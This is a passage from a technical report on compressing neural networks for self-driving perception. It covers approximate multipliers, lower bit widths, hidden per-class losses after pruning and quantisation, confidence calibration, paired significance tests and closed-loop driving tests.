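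On images of people and vehicles from COCO, a general photo dataset, mAP was 60.47 at 32 bits, 60.39 with exact 16-bit arithmetic and 60.16 with approximate arithmetic. The approximate version kept 99.5% of the 32-bit score and missed 4,174 objects, four fewer than the exact 16-bit version.

Few of those photographs show a road from a driver's position, so Caro and colleagues also used video from vehicles. Because the video had no labels, they counted the 32-bit network's detections as correct. The scores therefore measure agreement with that network, even where it was wrong. Simulating the arithmetic took 45 minutes per frame, which limited them to about 30 seconds of each video.

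| Version | mAP, single frames | Missed, single frames | mAP, three-frame average | Missed, three-frame average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 16-bit | 95.00 | 1,472 | 96.21 | 1,184 |
| Approximate 16-bit | 93.96 | 1,627 | 97.14 | 1,352 |

When detections were averaged over three frames, approximate arithmetic raised mAP by almost a point but also increased missed objects by 14%. A team that looked only at mAP would conclude that the detector had improved.

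A network that uses an approximate multiplier may miss the same object in several successive frames, because the multiplier repeats its errors and the frames are similar. Averaging three frames reduced the share of missed objects only from 3.1% to 2.7%, which suggests that many misses lasted longer than one frame. Caro and colleagues argue that occasional misses do little harm because a vehicle combines several frames and sensors, which is reasonable for isolated misses but less so for repeated ones.

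They also found that the approximate detector mostly missed small vehicles, and they consider these less important because the vehicles are far away. But objects that look small can still be close enough to matter for braking. By the earlier calculation, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour on a wet road may have to react to a pedestrian 39 metres ahead. At 40 metres, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills about 0.07% of a widescreen camera image with a 60-degree field of view. That is well below 0.3%, the size at which the share of correct detections began to fall for vehicles, and just above 0.06%, below which it fell more steeply.

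The study shows that a detector can still work with mild approximation, but it gives a chip designer little reason to use it. Caro and colleagues did not measure power but cited the original designs' savings of 28% for the adder and up to 31% for the multiplier. They also started from floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 18.5 times as much energy as an exact 8-bit integer one, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

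### Transformers

There appears to be no comparable test for driving transformers such as BEVFormer, so the closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Meng and colleagues put approximate 8-bit multipliers into four vision transformers and retrained them on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Original, 32-bit | 92% power | 67% power | 45% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
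| ViT-S | 74.63 | 75.17 | 75.53 | 69.36 |
| ViT-B | 81.10 | 69.65 | 75.55 | 71.65 |
| DeiT-S | 81.04 | 76.72 | 77.19 | 74.83 |
| Swin-S | 83.06 | 80.24 | 80.92 | 78.89 |

Only ViT-S kept 99% of its original accuracy with any of the multipliers. But all four networks were more accurate with the 67% multiplier than with the almost exact 92% one, so multiplier errors were probably not the main cause of the loss at those settings. The networks used a single scale for each layer's weights and were retrained for only five passes over 100,000 images. The comparison does not include an exact 8-bit version with the same retraining, which would show how much of the loss the multipliers caused.

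### Recovering the accuracy

#### Retraining

Retraining adjusts the weights to compensate for the multiplier's errors, but it requires calculating how much each product changes when its inputs change slightly. With exact multiplication, raising the activation x by 1 raises the product wx by w. Most retraining methods use the same rate of change for an approximate multiplier, although its output may jump or stay flat as x changes.

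Meng and colleagues instead estimate the slope from the multiplier's own outputs and store it in a table. Across 14 multipliers, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 28.8% before retraining, 89.0% after retraining with the usual assumption, and 91.7% after retraining with the new slopes. Exact 8-bit multiplication gave 93.7%. The new slopes helped most for multipliers with large errors. For the best multipliers, both methods came within half a percentage point of exact multiplication.

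Saha and colleagues avoided multiplication errors by restricting the weights. One of their multipliers gives the exact product for 80 of the 256 possible weight values, whatever the activation. They retrained networks to use almost only those values, then rounded the few exceptions. On ImageNet, this reduced ResNet-18's accuracy loss from 17.1 to 0.6 points. MobileNetV2's fell from 4.2 to 2.3 points, which is still more than a 99% limit would allow.

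The network's weights have to be limited to values that the approximate multiplier multiplies exactly. When Saha and colleagues used multipliers that were not exact for the chosen weight values, accuracy often fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing. Two of their circuits were exact for only 12 values, and networks retrained to use only those values reached accuracies of 65.52% (ResNet-18) and 15.18% (MobileNetV2). After such retraining, the multiplier makes no errors in the layers it runs, so the method is in effect coarse quantisation. Twelve values fit into 4 bits, so an exact multiplier for 4-bit weights would be the natural alternative to test.

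#### Correcting the bias

Removing a known bias can take much less work than retraining. A designer can build a correction into the multiplier, as in the FPGA tests above, or a software team can add the expected shortfall to each neuron's offset b, which the network already uses. In the example with 576 products, adding 72 to the offset would remove the bias term and reduce the expected squared error from 5,319 to 135, so the typical error would fall from 73 to 12.

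The right correction depends on the data. If the average error per product changed from −0.125 to −0.100 at night, the same correction would leave an error of 14, larger than the spread of errors that remains after correction. Teams should measure the average error separately for each filter and driving condition. If it varies widely, a circuit with a smaller bias is safer than a fixed correction.

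#### Different multipliers for different layers

A network may tolerate approximation in some layers but not in others. Mrazek and colleagues replaced the multipliers in ResNet-8 with approximate ones, one layer at a time. Approximating a late layer that performs 28% of the multiplications gave the best compromise between accuracy and power. Approximating the first layer saved almost no power, because that layer performs only 2% of the multiplications.

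With ten multipliers to choose from for each of 50 layers, there are 10⁵⁰ possible combinations, so finding the best one is difficult. The methods ALWANN and MARLIN use genetic search, but *FAMES* (2024) describes this as impractical for datasets as large as ImageNet because it needs so many trials. Testing each multiplier in one layer at a time would take only 500 trials, but would miss interactions between layers.

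Accelerators usually run many layers on the same multipliers, so varying the level of approximation by layer would require several types of multiplier or one that can switch between modes. The extra circuitry offsets part of the saving from approximation.

### Exact multipliers with fewer bits

The main alternative to approximate multiplication is exact multiplication at a lower bit width. Meng and colleagues estimated the power of both kinds of multiplier with the same design software and 7-nanometre circuit library, so the estimates are comparable. The accuracy figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and use the better of their two new retraining methods for the approximate circuits.

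| Multiplier | Power | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 8-bit | 22.93 µW | 93.73% |
| Exact 7-bit | 15.72 µW | 93.61% |
| Exact 6-bit | 10.47 µW | Not reported |
| Exact 4-bit | 3.03 µW | Not reported |
| Approximate 7-bit (06Q) | 7.90 µW | 93.33% |
| Approximate 8-bit (2NDH) | 6.48 µW | 93.03% |
| Approximate 8-bit (17R6) | 4.60 µW | 91.56% |

Going from exact 8-bit to exact 7-bit multiplication cuts power by 31% and accuracy by 0.12 points. The exact 4-bit multiplier uses less power than any of the approximate 8-bit ones. Approximation looks most attractive between these widths. The approximate 7-bit circuit in the table uses a quarter less power than the exact 6-bit one and loses little accuracy, but we can't tell which is better without an accuracy figure for the 6-bit multiplier.

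*The Effects of Approximate Multiplication on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) argues that designers can also combine approximate multipliers with lower bit widths, since an approximate multiplier can have any number of bits. Meng and colleagues tested a truncated 4-bit multiplier that uses 2.40 µW. After retraining on ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 74.38% accuracy, compared with 76.62% at 32 bits. Most of the power saving came from reducing the bit width from 8 to 4, which saves 19.9 µW per multiplier. Truncating the 4-bit circuit saves another 0.6 µW.

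The saving shrinks further in a complete accelerator. Zheng and colleagues' multiplier used 48% less power than an exact one, but it cut the power of three accelerator modules by only 3.5, 7 and 10%, because the rest of each module, including its adders and storage, used as much power as before. If main memory accounted for half of the system's energy, a 10% saving in the module would reduce the total by at most 5%. Lowering the bit width saves energy in memory as well.

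For a network that meets its accuracy budget at 6 or 4 bits, exact arithmetic at that precision is the better first choice. An approximate 8-bit multiplier might save power in perception networks that lose too much accuracy below 8 bits. The designer would have to test the network's accuracy with that multiplier, because a network that is sensitive to rounding may also be sensitive to errors in multiplication.

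### Whether any production vehicle uses them

There appears to be no public documentation of a production vehicle chip that uses approximate multipliers. The closest example is Scorpio, an automated-driving chip from the start-up Recogni, which attributes part of the chip's low power use to "novel logarithmic computation". Recogni reported performance of 1,000 TOPS at 25 watts and said several carmakers and suppliers were evaluating the chip, but did not name a production vehicle.

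Recogni's arithmetic also differs from the circuits above. Multiplying numbers stored as logarithms needs only addition, but adding the products is harder, and Recogni approximated that step. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Recogni second generation chips to focus on data center AI inference*, networks for the first chips needed quantization-aware training (QAT). xpu.pub's *Log-Computing Pioneer Recogni Rebrands as Tensordyne* (2025) reports that the company has since changed its name and moved from cars to data centres.

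Bosch, an established supplier, has also studied approximate circuits for automotive perception. *Paradigm On Approximate Compute for Complex Perception-Based Neural Networks*, by Guntoro and De la Parra, describes this work, but its summary gives no accuracy or power figures.

A carmaker that buys its chips can therefore leave approximate multipliers out of its plans for now. A company designing its own accelerator should first find the lowest bit width at which exact multiplication meets its accuracy requirement, then estimate how much approximation would save across the whole system. If the saving is still worthwhile, the company should simulate the approximate multiplier in its own detector, retrain the network and check accuracy on distant objects separately. The chip should also be able to switch back to exact multiplication, because a software update cannot fix a multiplier that proves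 unsuitable for a later network.

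## Finding errors that average accuracy hides

Two networks with the same average accuracy can fail on different objects. If a compressed detector misses 190 objects that the original found, but finds 190 others that the original missed, its recall is unchanged, even if many of the new misses are pedestrians at night. A team can find such changes by running both networks on the same images and comparing their detections object by object, then splitting the results by class, size, distance, weather and light.

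### Lost and gained detections

Each labelled object has one of four outcomes: both networks detect it, neither does, only the original does (a lost detection), or only the compressed network does (a gained detection). The table gives an invented example.

| Group | Objects | Found by original | Lost | Gained | Found after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, day | 8,000 | 7,600 | 60 | 130 | 7,670 |
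| Cars, night | 1,000 | 850 | 30 | 35 | 855 |
| Pedestrians, day | 800 | 720 | 25 | 15 | 710 |
| Pedestrians, night | 200 | 130 | 75 | 10 | 65 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,300 | 190 | 190 | 9,300 |

Overall recall is 93% before and after compression, but recall for pedestrians at night falls from 65% to 32.5%. For all pedestrians, it falls from 85% to 77.5%, so a limit on the recall lost in each class would reveal a problem but wouldn't show that most of the loss occurs at night.

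The set of cases a model gets right can change a lot even when the total barely changes. Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, tested language models that repair faulty programs. One model repaired 61 of 525 bugs before 4-bit quantisation and 58 afterwards, but only 29 bugs were repaired both times. The models choose their words partly at random, which may explain some of the difference. However, a less heavily quantised version of the same model repaired 60 bugs, and far more of these were bugs the original had also repaired.

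Object-by-object results can also miss changes over time. In *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, quantising two parts of a warehouse system to 8 bits raised its average tracking score from 47.0% to 47.8%. But the average length of a person's track fell from 60.0 to 12.3 seconds, because the system kept losing people and starting new tracks. A car that did this would have to keep re-estimating how fast a pedestrian was moving.

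#### Why the same images give a sharper test

Suppose the original network finds 900 of 1,000 cyclists and the compressed one finds 880. If each network had seen a different set of 1,000 cyclists, the standard error of the difference in recall would be

√(0.90 · 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.88 · 0.12 / 1,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. When both networks see the same cyclists, they agree on most of them, and only the disagreements add uncertainty. With b lost and c gained detections among n objects, the standard error is

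√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If, in a test on 1,000 cyclists, the compressed network misses 30 that the original detected and detects 10 that the original missed, the detection rate falls by 2 points. That is more than three times the standard error of 0.63 points. Testing the two networks on separate sets would require about five times as many cyclists for the same precision.

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If compression made no difference to recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur only about 0.2% of the time. A split at least as uneven as the table's 25 to 15 for pedestrians by day would occur about 15% of the time, so that result is not firm evidence of a loss.

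A compressed network may exceed its accuracy-loss budget even when the measured loss is small. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 cyclists, it misses 12 that the original network detected and detects 10 that the original missed. The net loss is 0.2 percentage points, but the true loss could be as high as about 1 point at 95% confidence. If the budget were 0.5 points, the team would need to test more cyclists before accepting the network.

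### The study that began this work

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined how compression affects individual classes and images when average accuracy barely changes. Their main test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They gradually removed the smallest weights during training, and separately tested quantisation on trained networks. For each setting, they trained 30 networks from different random starts to distinguish the effect of compression from ordinary variation between training runs.

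To find unevenly affected classes, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class. For each class, this gave 30 values for the original networks and 30 for the compressed ones. They compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ, and counted the class as unevenly affected if a difference that large would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time. A class that loses as much accuracy as the average is therefore not counted, but a class can be counted if it loses much less than the average or even gains accuracy.

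For each image, they also compared the most common answer among the 30 original networks with the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks, and called the image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the two differed. This comparison doesn't require knowing the image's correct label, and either answer may be correct.

| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Unevenly affected classes (of 1,000) | Images with a changed answer (of 50,000) |
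|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Among the affected classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Pruning therefore mainly harmed some classes, while many others improved slightly relative to the average.

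#### The noise floor

With 1,000 classes, a 5% test flags about 50 by chance even if compression has no effect. It flagged 58 after conversion to 16-bit floating point, which lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points. The 68 classes flagged at 30% sparsity are therefore weak evidence of uneven damage, while the 637 at 90% are far too many to be due to chance. The 119 flagged after conversion to 8-bit fixed point are clearly more than chance would produce, but almost half of them could be false alarms.

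The image counts need the same caution. The 16-bit networks disagreed with the originals on more images than the 30% pruned networks did. Converting a network to 16 bits should leave nearly all its answers unchanged, so most of the 2,019 disagreements probably come from comparing two separately trained groups of networks. The 8-bit counts are barely higher, and only the 70% and 90% pruned networks have clearly higher counts. A team that quantises a finished network can avoid most of this noise by comparing the network with its own quantised copy.

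#### Weaker effects on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning affected one of the ten classes unevenly at 30% and 50% sparsity, none at 70% and two at 90%. If the classes were independent, a test at the 5% significance level would flag at least one of the ten by chance about 40% of the time, so these results barely differ from what chance would produce.

Hooker and colleagues suspect that the loss was even because the pruned network still had enough weights for ten classes of small images. It may also have been even because overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points at 90% sparsity, which left little loss to spread unevenly across classes. In either case, an even loss on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that a driving network would also lose accuracy evenly.

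#### What the sensitive images had in common

The images that networks classified differently after compression were hard even for uncompressed networks. An uncompressed ResNet-50 correctly classified 39.8% of the images sensitive to 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 sensitive and ordinary images without telling them which were which. The sensitive images more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20%, compared with 9% of the ordinary images), contained several objects (59%, compared with 40%) or involved a choice between very similar classes (44%, compared with 9%).

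Some changed answers are therefore not errors, and a team should check the labels of lost detections before counting them as errors. It should correct wrong labels but keep difficult images, even those that are hard to label, because some show hazards the car must brake for, such as a half-hidden pedestrian.

Corrected errors and new ones can also cancel almost completely. In a test on celebrity portraits, the network had to decide whether a person was blond. There were only two possible answers, so every changed answer either corrected an error or introduced one. Pruning 70% of the weights changed the most common answer for about 5% of the images, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

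### Rare classes

ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images per class, but in driving data some road users appear far less often than others. Medical data has a similar imbalance because some diseases are rare. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two kinds of network trained on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They used four pruning methods at sparsities up to 95% and repeated each test with three random seeds. In the X-ray training data, the most common label was 507 times as frequent as the rarest.

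Rarer conditions generally lost 20% of their average precision at lower sparsities than common ones, and had lost more by 95% sparsity. This held for all four methods, although some conditions did not follow the pattern. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential for the rare disease. They did not test this explanation directly. One X-ray condition had only 55 test images, so its score is uncertain.

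The pruning method SNIP, which ranks weights by their effect on the training loss, preserved rare classes best. The ranking may not be the reason, because Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP networks after pruning but did not retrain those pruned by weight size. They also compared heat maps of the image regions that influenced each answer. How much these maps changed depended on the pruning method but not consistently on how common the disease was, so heat maps would be a poor way to find damage to rare classes.

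Quantisation can cause similar hidden losses. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) took four networks that classify breast tumours as malignant or benign and quantised them to 8 bits. For Wide ResNet-50, accuracy fell only from 69.5 to 68.5%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 65.1 to 51.5. For the transformer ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 71.7 to 65.3% and F1 from 61.3 to 23.7. Such a low F1 suggests that the quantised network classified many malignant tumours as benign, although the result varied widely between training runs.

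#### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

The most direct driving evidence comes from *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Cygert and Czyżewski, 2021), which covers a camera detector pruned during training on BDD100K, a varied set of American driving images. The table's object counts come from *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (Karjol and Hanna, 2026), which uses the same dataset. The last column gives results for a pruned network that Cygert and Czyżewski trained with extra weight on mistakes in rare classes.

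| Class | Labelled objects | Original score | 70% of filters pruned | Change | Pruned, rare classes weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 714,000 | 0.408 | 0.388 | −5% | 0.389 |
| Person | 91,000 | 0.318 | 0.266 | −16% | 0.276 |
| Bicycle | 7,000 | 0.221 | 0.163 | −26% | 0.185 |
| Rider | 5,000 | 0.256 | 0.193 | −25% | 0.222 |
| Motorcycle | 3,000 | 0.218 | 0.150 | −31% | 0.179 |

Rarer classes tended to lose a larger share of their score here, and the share motorcycles lost was six times that of cars. Giving rare classes more weight in training recovered a little under half of what riders and motorcycles had lost, with almost no effect on cars. This only requires changing the training loss function, so it is worth trying before reducing the sparsity.

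The pattern was less regular on Cityscapes, a smaller dataset recorded mostly in German cities. Riders lost 2.5% of their score, cars 3% and trains 55%. Rarity is a useful warning sign, but a team still has to measure every class that matters. Appearance may also matter. In *MCAQ-YOLO* (2025), low bit widths reduced accuracy more for people than for rigid, simple objects such as helmets.

When Karjol and Hanna quantised YOLOv8 detectors to 8 bits, the small version's mAP fell from 0.533 to 0.502. Its precision rose from 0.633 to 0.653, but its recall fell from 0.480 to 0.421, so the share of objects it missed rose from 52 to 58%. A version trained to imitate a larger network changed in much the same way. They emphasise that this version raised fewer false alarms than the quantised large network, but the extra misses matter more for a pedestrian in the road. Lowering the confidence threshold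 might recover some of the missed objects but also cause more false alarms. They report separate scores for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only before quantisation, so it is unclear which road users account for the new misses.

### Night, weather and noise

A compressed network can lose little accuracy in clear daylight but much more in bad conditions, as the drop in prune potential on corrupted images suggests. Cygert and Czyżewski tested this with EuroCity Persons, a dataset of people in European streets. They trained detectors only on daytime images, with or without random changes to colour, blur and noise, and evaluated them on daytime and night-time images.

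| Training images | Filters pruned | mAP, day | mAP, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.468 | 0.392 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.431 | 0.340 |
| Randomly altered | 0% | 0.456 | 0.419 |
| Randomly altered | 70% | 0.418 | 0.381 |

With ordinary training, pruning lowered accuracy by 3.7 points during the day and 5.2 at night. With training on altered images, pruning lowered it by 3.8 points both day and night, and the pruned network was almost as accurate at night as the unpruned one trained on ordinary images. Training on altered images reduced daytime accuracy by about a point.

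Simulated weather had a larger effect. Removing 30% of the filters left mAP on clean Cityscapes images at 0.352, but lowered it from 0.152 to 0.134 on images with simulated snow, fog, or changed brightness or contrast. Removing 70% lowered mAP by 6% on clean images and by 42% on the weather images. Training on altered images reduced the 42% loss to 14%, although the training images included no snow or fog. It helped less with noise, where the network with 70% of its filters removed still lost almost half of its mAP.

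Quantised detectors are also sensitive to noise. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector, converted to 8 bits, on everyday photographs. On clean images, the smallest lost 18% of its mAP and the largest lost 6%, whereas in Karjol and Hanna's tests the larger YOLOv8 lost more than the smaller one. With moderate noise, the largest YOLO12 scored about 15% lower than its 32-bit version on the same images. For most sizes, blur widened the gap much less or not at all.

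Karimov and colleagues tried to prevent this by making half of the calibration images noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded. This helped the largest network under noise but lowered its mAP on clean images from 0.520 to 0.503, and it did not consistently help the other four networks. A network calibrated with night and fog images therefore still needs to be tested at night and in fog.

#### Recti-Q

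*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) measured the accuracy gap between clean and corrupted images at lower bit widths and tried to reduce it. Quantising the DeiT-Small transformer's weights to 4 bits without calibration data lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points on clean ImageNet images, from 79.85 to 78.94%, and by 5.6 points on images with severe contrast loss, from 39.46 to 33.84%.

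Their repair leaves the quantised network alone and adds a small correction to its final scores. If u is the list of features that enters the last layer, the corrected scores are

z = W·u + (α / r) · B·A·u

W is the quantised last layer. A reduces the features to r numbers, here 64, and B turns those into a correction for each class. The factor α / r scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from the quantised network's outputs. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained only A and B, using 5% of ImageNet's training images and no corrupted ones. Adding A and B increased the network's size from 26.16 to 26.50 megabytes, so a carmaker could in principle send a repair like this to cars as a small update.

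The next table averages their results for four severe corruptions: contrast loss and three kinds of noise.

| Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.85% | 34.0% | – |
| 4 | 78.94% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 73.61% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 4.61% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The clearest example is the 3-bit network, which kept 92% of its accuracy on clean images but only about a third of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

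At 4 bits, the repair recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to low contrast, but only 0.3 to 0.4 of the roughly 4 points lost to each kind of noise. The contrast result is the best of the four, so taken alone it overstates the repair's benefit. At 2 bits, the features no longer contained enough information for the correction to help.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and quantisation barely changed its accuracy. But its size fell only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, so most of its weights evidently stayed at higher precision, and the result is weak evidence on whether convolutional networks tolerate 4 bits. The repair raised this network's accuracy on one kind of noise from 19.7 to 27.0%, well above the original network's 19.8%. Quantisation had caused almost no loss there, so the gain must have another source, such as the additional training. A fair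 test would add the same correction to the 32-bit network. The method would also need testing on a detector, which must locate objects as well as classify them.

### Confidence after compression

A detector assigns a confidence to each object, which the vehicle's software may use to decide whether to report, track or brake for that object. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of detections with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Compression can disturb calibration without changing many of the detector's answers.

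*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes an extreme case in a detector that measures cucumbers. Its output combined box coordinates from 0 to 640 with confidences from 0 to 1, and 8-bit quantisation gave them one shared scale with steps of 7.71. Every confidence rounded to zero, so the detector reported nothing. Leaving the output layers unquantised fixed this but reduced the speed-up from 2.43 to 1.37 times. A team would notice this failure immediately, but might miss smaller shifts in confidence that remove only the detections closest to the threshold.

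The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts detections into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of detections in bin i and N is the total. Large bins dominate the sum, which is why *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) considers it less informative for safety work. Suppose 9,900 car detections have a confidence of 0.9 and 90% are correct, while 100 detections of pedestrians at night have a confidence of 0.8 and only half are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, which looks excellent.

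*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) proposes a calibration measure that also sorts detections by properties of the box, such as its position. This could reveal poor calibration among small or distant objects. But these measures cover only objects that the detector reports. A detector that stops reporting pedestrians at night may appear better calibrated, so the team also has to check recall.

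Little published work appears to address calibration in compressed driving detectors. Karjol and Hanna describe their higher precision as better calibration, but precision at a single threshold does not measure calibration. Most of the relevant evidence concerns language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that pruning could make calibration error fluctuate much more than accuracy. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), some compressed models remained fairly confident on questions that they had answered correctly before compression and now got wrong.

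*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) is closer to driving because it tested models that answer questions about images. Reducing the weights to 4 bits hardly affected accuracy but made the models' confidence a worse guide to which answers were wrong. In severe low light, confidence was unreliable in every version, compressed or not. The tests used only about 100 images per condition, so the results justify measuring calibration in low light but don't give a reliable estimate of how much it will change.

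If calibration has shifted, the team can adjust the confidences or reset the threshold without retraining the network. It should do this using images that are not in the final test, and check the results for pedestrians at night separately from those for cars by day.

### How many cases are enough

If a network newly misses a share p of a rare kind of object, the probability of seeing no new misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 3/n rule used earlier, so if 1,000 cases show no new misses, the upper limit on p is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. One new miss raises the limit to about 0.47%, and three raise it to 0.78%.

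Consecutive video frames are not independent cases, so they count for less. If each pedestrian appears in m frames and the results within a sequence have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent cases. Suppose 1,000 frames show 50 pedestrians for 20 frames each, and ρ is 0.8. They are worth only about 62 cases, and if there are no new misses, the upper limit is almost 5% instead of 0.3%. The team can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, so it is safer to count the 50 pedestrians as 50 cases, which gives a limit of about 6%.

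The paired test also assumes independent cases, and video frames from the same encounter are not independent. The team should therefore record one result per encounter, such as whether the network detected the pedestrian before the last moment to brake. Alternatively, it can repeatedly draw random samples of whole encounters and recalculate the accuracy loss each time to see how much it varies.

#### Using unlabelled footage

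Rare cases are easier to collect than to label, but comparing two networks requires labels only where they disagree. If the networks disagree on 1% of 100,000 night images, people need to check only those 1,000 images to count the lost and gained detections. Finding objects that both networks miss would still require other labelled data.

Kotla and Gomez tested a similar method on mammograms. They compared the probabilities that the original and 8-bit networks gave for each image, and flagged the image if the similarity was below 0.8. For ResNet-50, this flagged 123 of 1,152 predictions. The 8-bit network was right in 30% of the flagged cases and 71% of the others.

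That difference is less impressive than it looks because the task has only two classes. Strong disagreement therefore usually means that the networks gave opposite answers, so one is right whenever the other is wrong. The original was right in about 70% of the flagged cases, so the quantised copy was right in about 30%. The method can still find changed answers without labels, but it requires running the original network on the same images, which a carmaker could do offline with recorded footage.

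### A test procedure

1. **Choose the groups before looking at the results.** Start with the classes, distances and conditions in the hazard analysis. Where there are no distance labels, use the object's height in pixels. Distance needs its own split because losses can be concentrated far from the car, as they were in the 8-bit CenterPoint.

2. **Run both networks as the car would.** Use the same images, the real chip and the intended confidence threshold. Match detections to labelled objects by the same rule for both networks.

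3. **Count lost and gained detections in each group.** Count false alarms separately, since they have no labelled object to match. Compare the upper limit of each loss with the group's budget, and treat a group with too few encounters as untested.

4. **Measure the noise floor.** Put a 16-bit copy of the original through the same comparison. If compression involved retraining, also compare the original with a second uncompressed network trained from a different random start. Losses no larger than these differences may have nothing to do with compression.

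5. **Look at the lost detections.** Correct wrong labels for both networks, and look for features that the groups do not cover, such as dark clothing, umbrellas or people behind parked cars.

6. **Confirm new findings on new drives.** Anyone who searches through enough groups and images will find some pattern by chance. Collect more encounters of the suspected kind and repeat the paired test on those alone.

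## Testing the compressed network in driving

A compressed network can lose a point of mean average precision (mAP) without changing how the car drives. It can also keep the same mAP and still make an error that sends the car through a stop line. The effect of an error depends on how long it lasts, where the object is and how the rest of the software uses the network's output. Engineers therefore need to test the network inside the driving system and on the chip that will run it.

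### How a missed detection reaches the brakes

Vehicles rarely act on a single detection. A tracker links detections from successive images, often with a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, the tracker uses the predicted position and the planned path barely changes.

The tracker must also judge when an object has gone. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, use a second filter for this. It estimates the probability that each object exists from the detector's measured detection rate d and false-alarm rate f. Leaving aside objects that come and go, each miss multiplies the odds that the object is there by

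(1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose the detection rate d is 90%, the false-alarm rate f is 1%, and the tracker assigns a 99% probability to a pedestrian being present. After one, two and three misses, that probability falls to 91%, 50% and 9%. If compression has lowered the detection rate to 80%, a miss is weaker evidence that the pedestrian has gone, and the correct figures are 95%, 80% and 45%. A tracker that still uses the old rate will drop the pedestrian too soon. Engineers should measure both rates again after compression and update the tracker with them, which doesn't require retraining the network.

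The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If the detector keeps missing the same person because of a dark coat, each further miss raises the tracker's estimate of the probability that the road is clear.

Position errors can change the car's planned path even when the detector finds every object. At 50 metres, an error of 0.6 degrees shifts a pedestrian's estimated position half a metre sideways, which may be enough to place them wrongly inside or outside the car's lane. Averaging over several images reduces random errors but not a constant shift. Random errors also affect the speed estimate. At ten images a second, if two successive positions are each wrong by 5 centimetres in opposite directions, the estimated speed changes by 1 metre a second before any filtering.

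### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay test, or open-loop test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the network and compare its outputs with labels or with the path that a human drove. Replay is easy to run and gives the original and compressed networks identical images. But the recorded car follows its original route regardless of the network's outputs, and other road users never react to those outputs. Ji and colleagues also note that about 75% of nuScenes scenes show driving straight ahead, so even a very simple planning network can score well.

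In a closed-loop test, the network's outputs steer the vehicle and so change its next inputs. Later outputs may correct a small steering error, or the error may carry the car into a position where the network performs badly.

Kim and colleagues ran replay and closed-loop tests on the original version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and on 13 pruned versions. On ordinary scenes, the seven versions with a replay error below 1.5 metres all had driving scores of at least 0.75, and the seven with larger errors all scored lower. Replay error therefore identified the badly damaged versions, but it did not help rank the better seven, among which the original had both the smallest error and the lowest driving score. A team can use replay to reject versions early and closed-loop tests to choose among the rest.

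#### Reading a driving score

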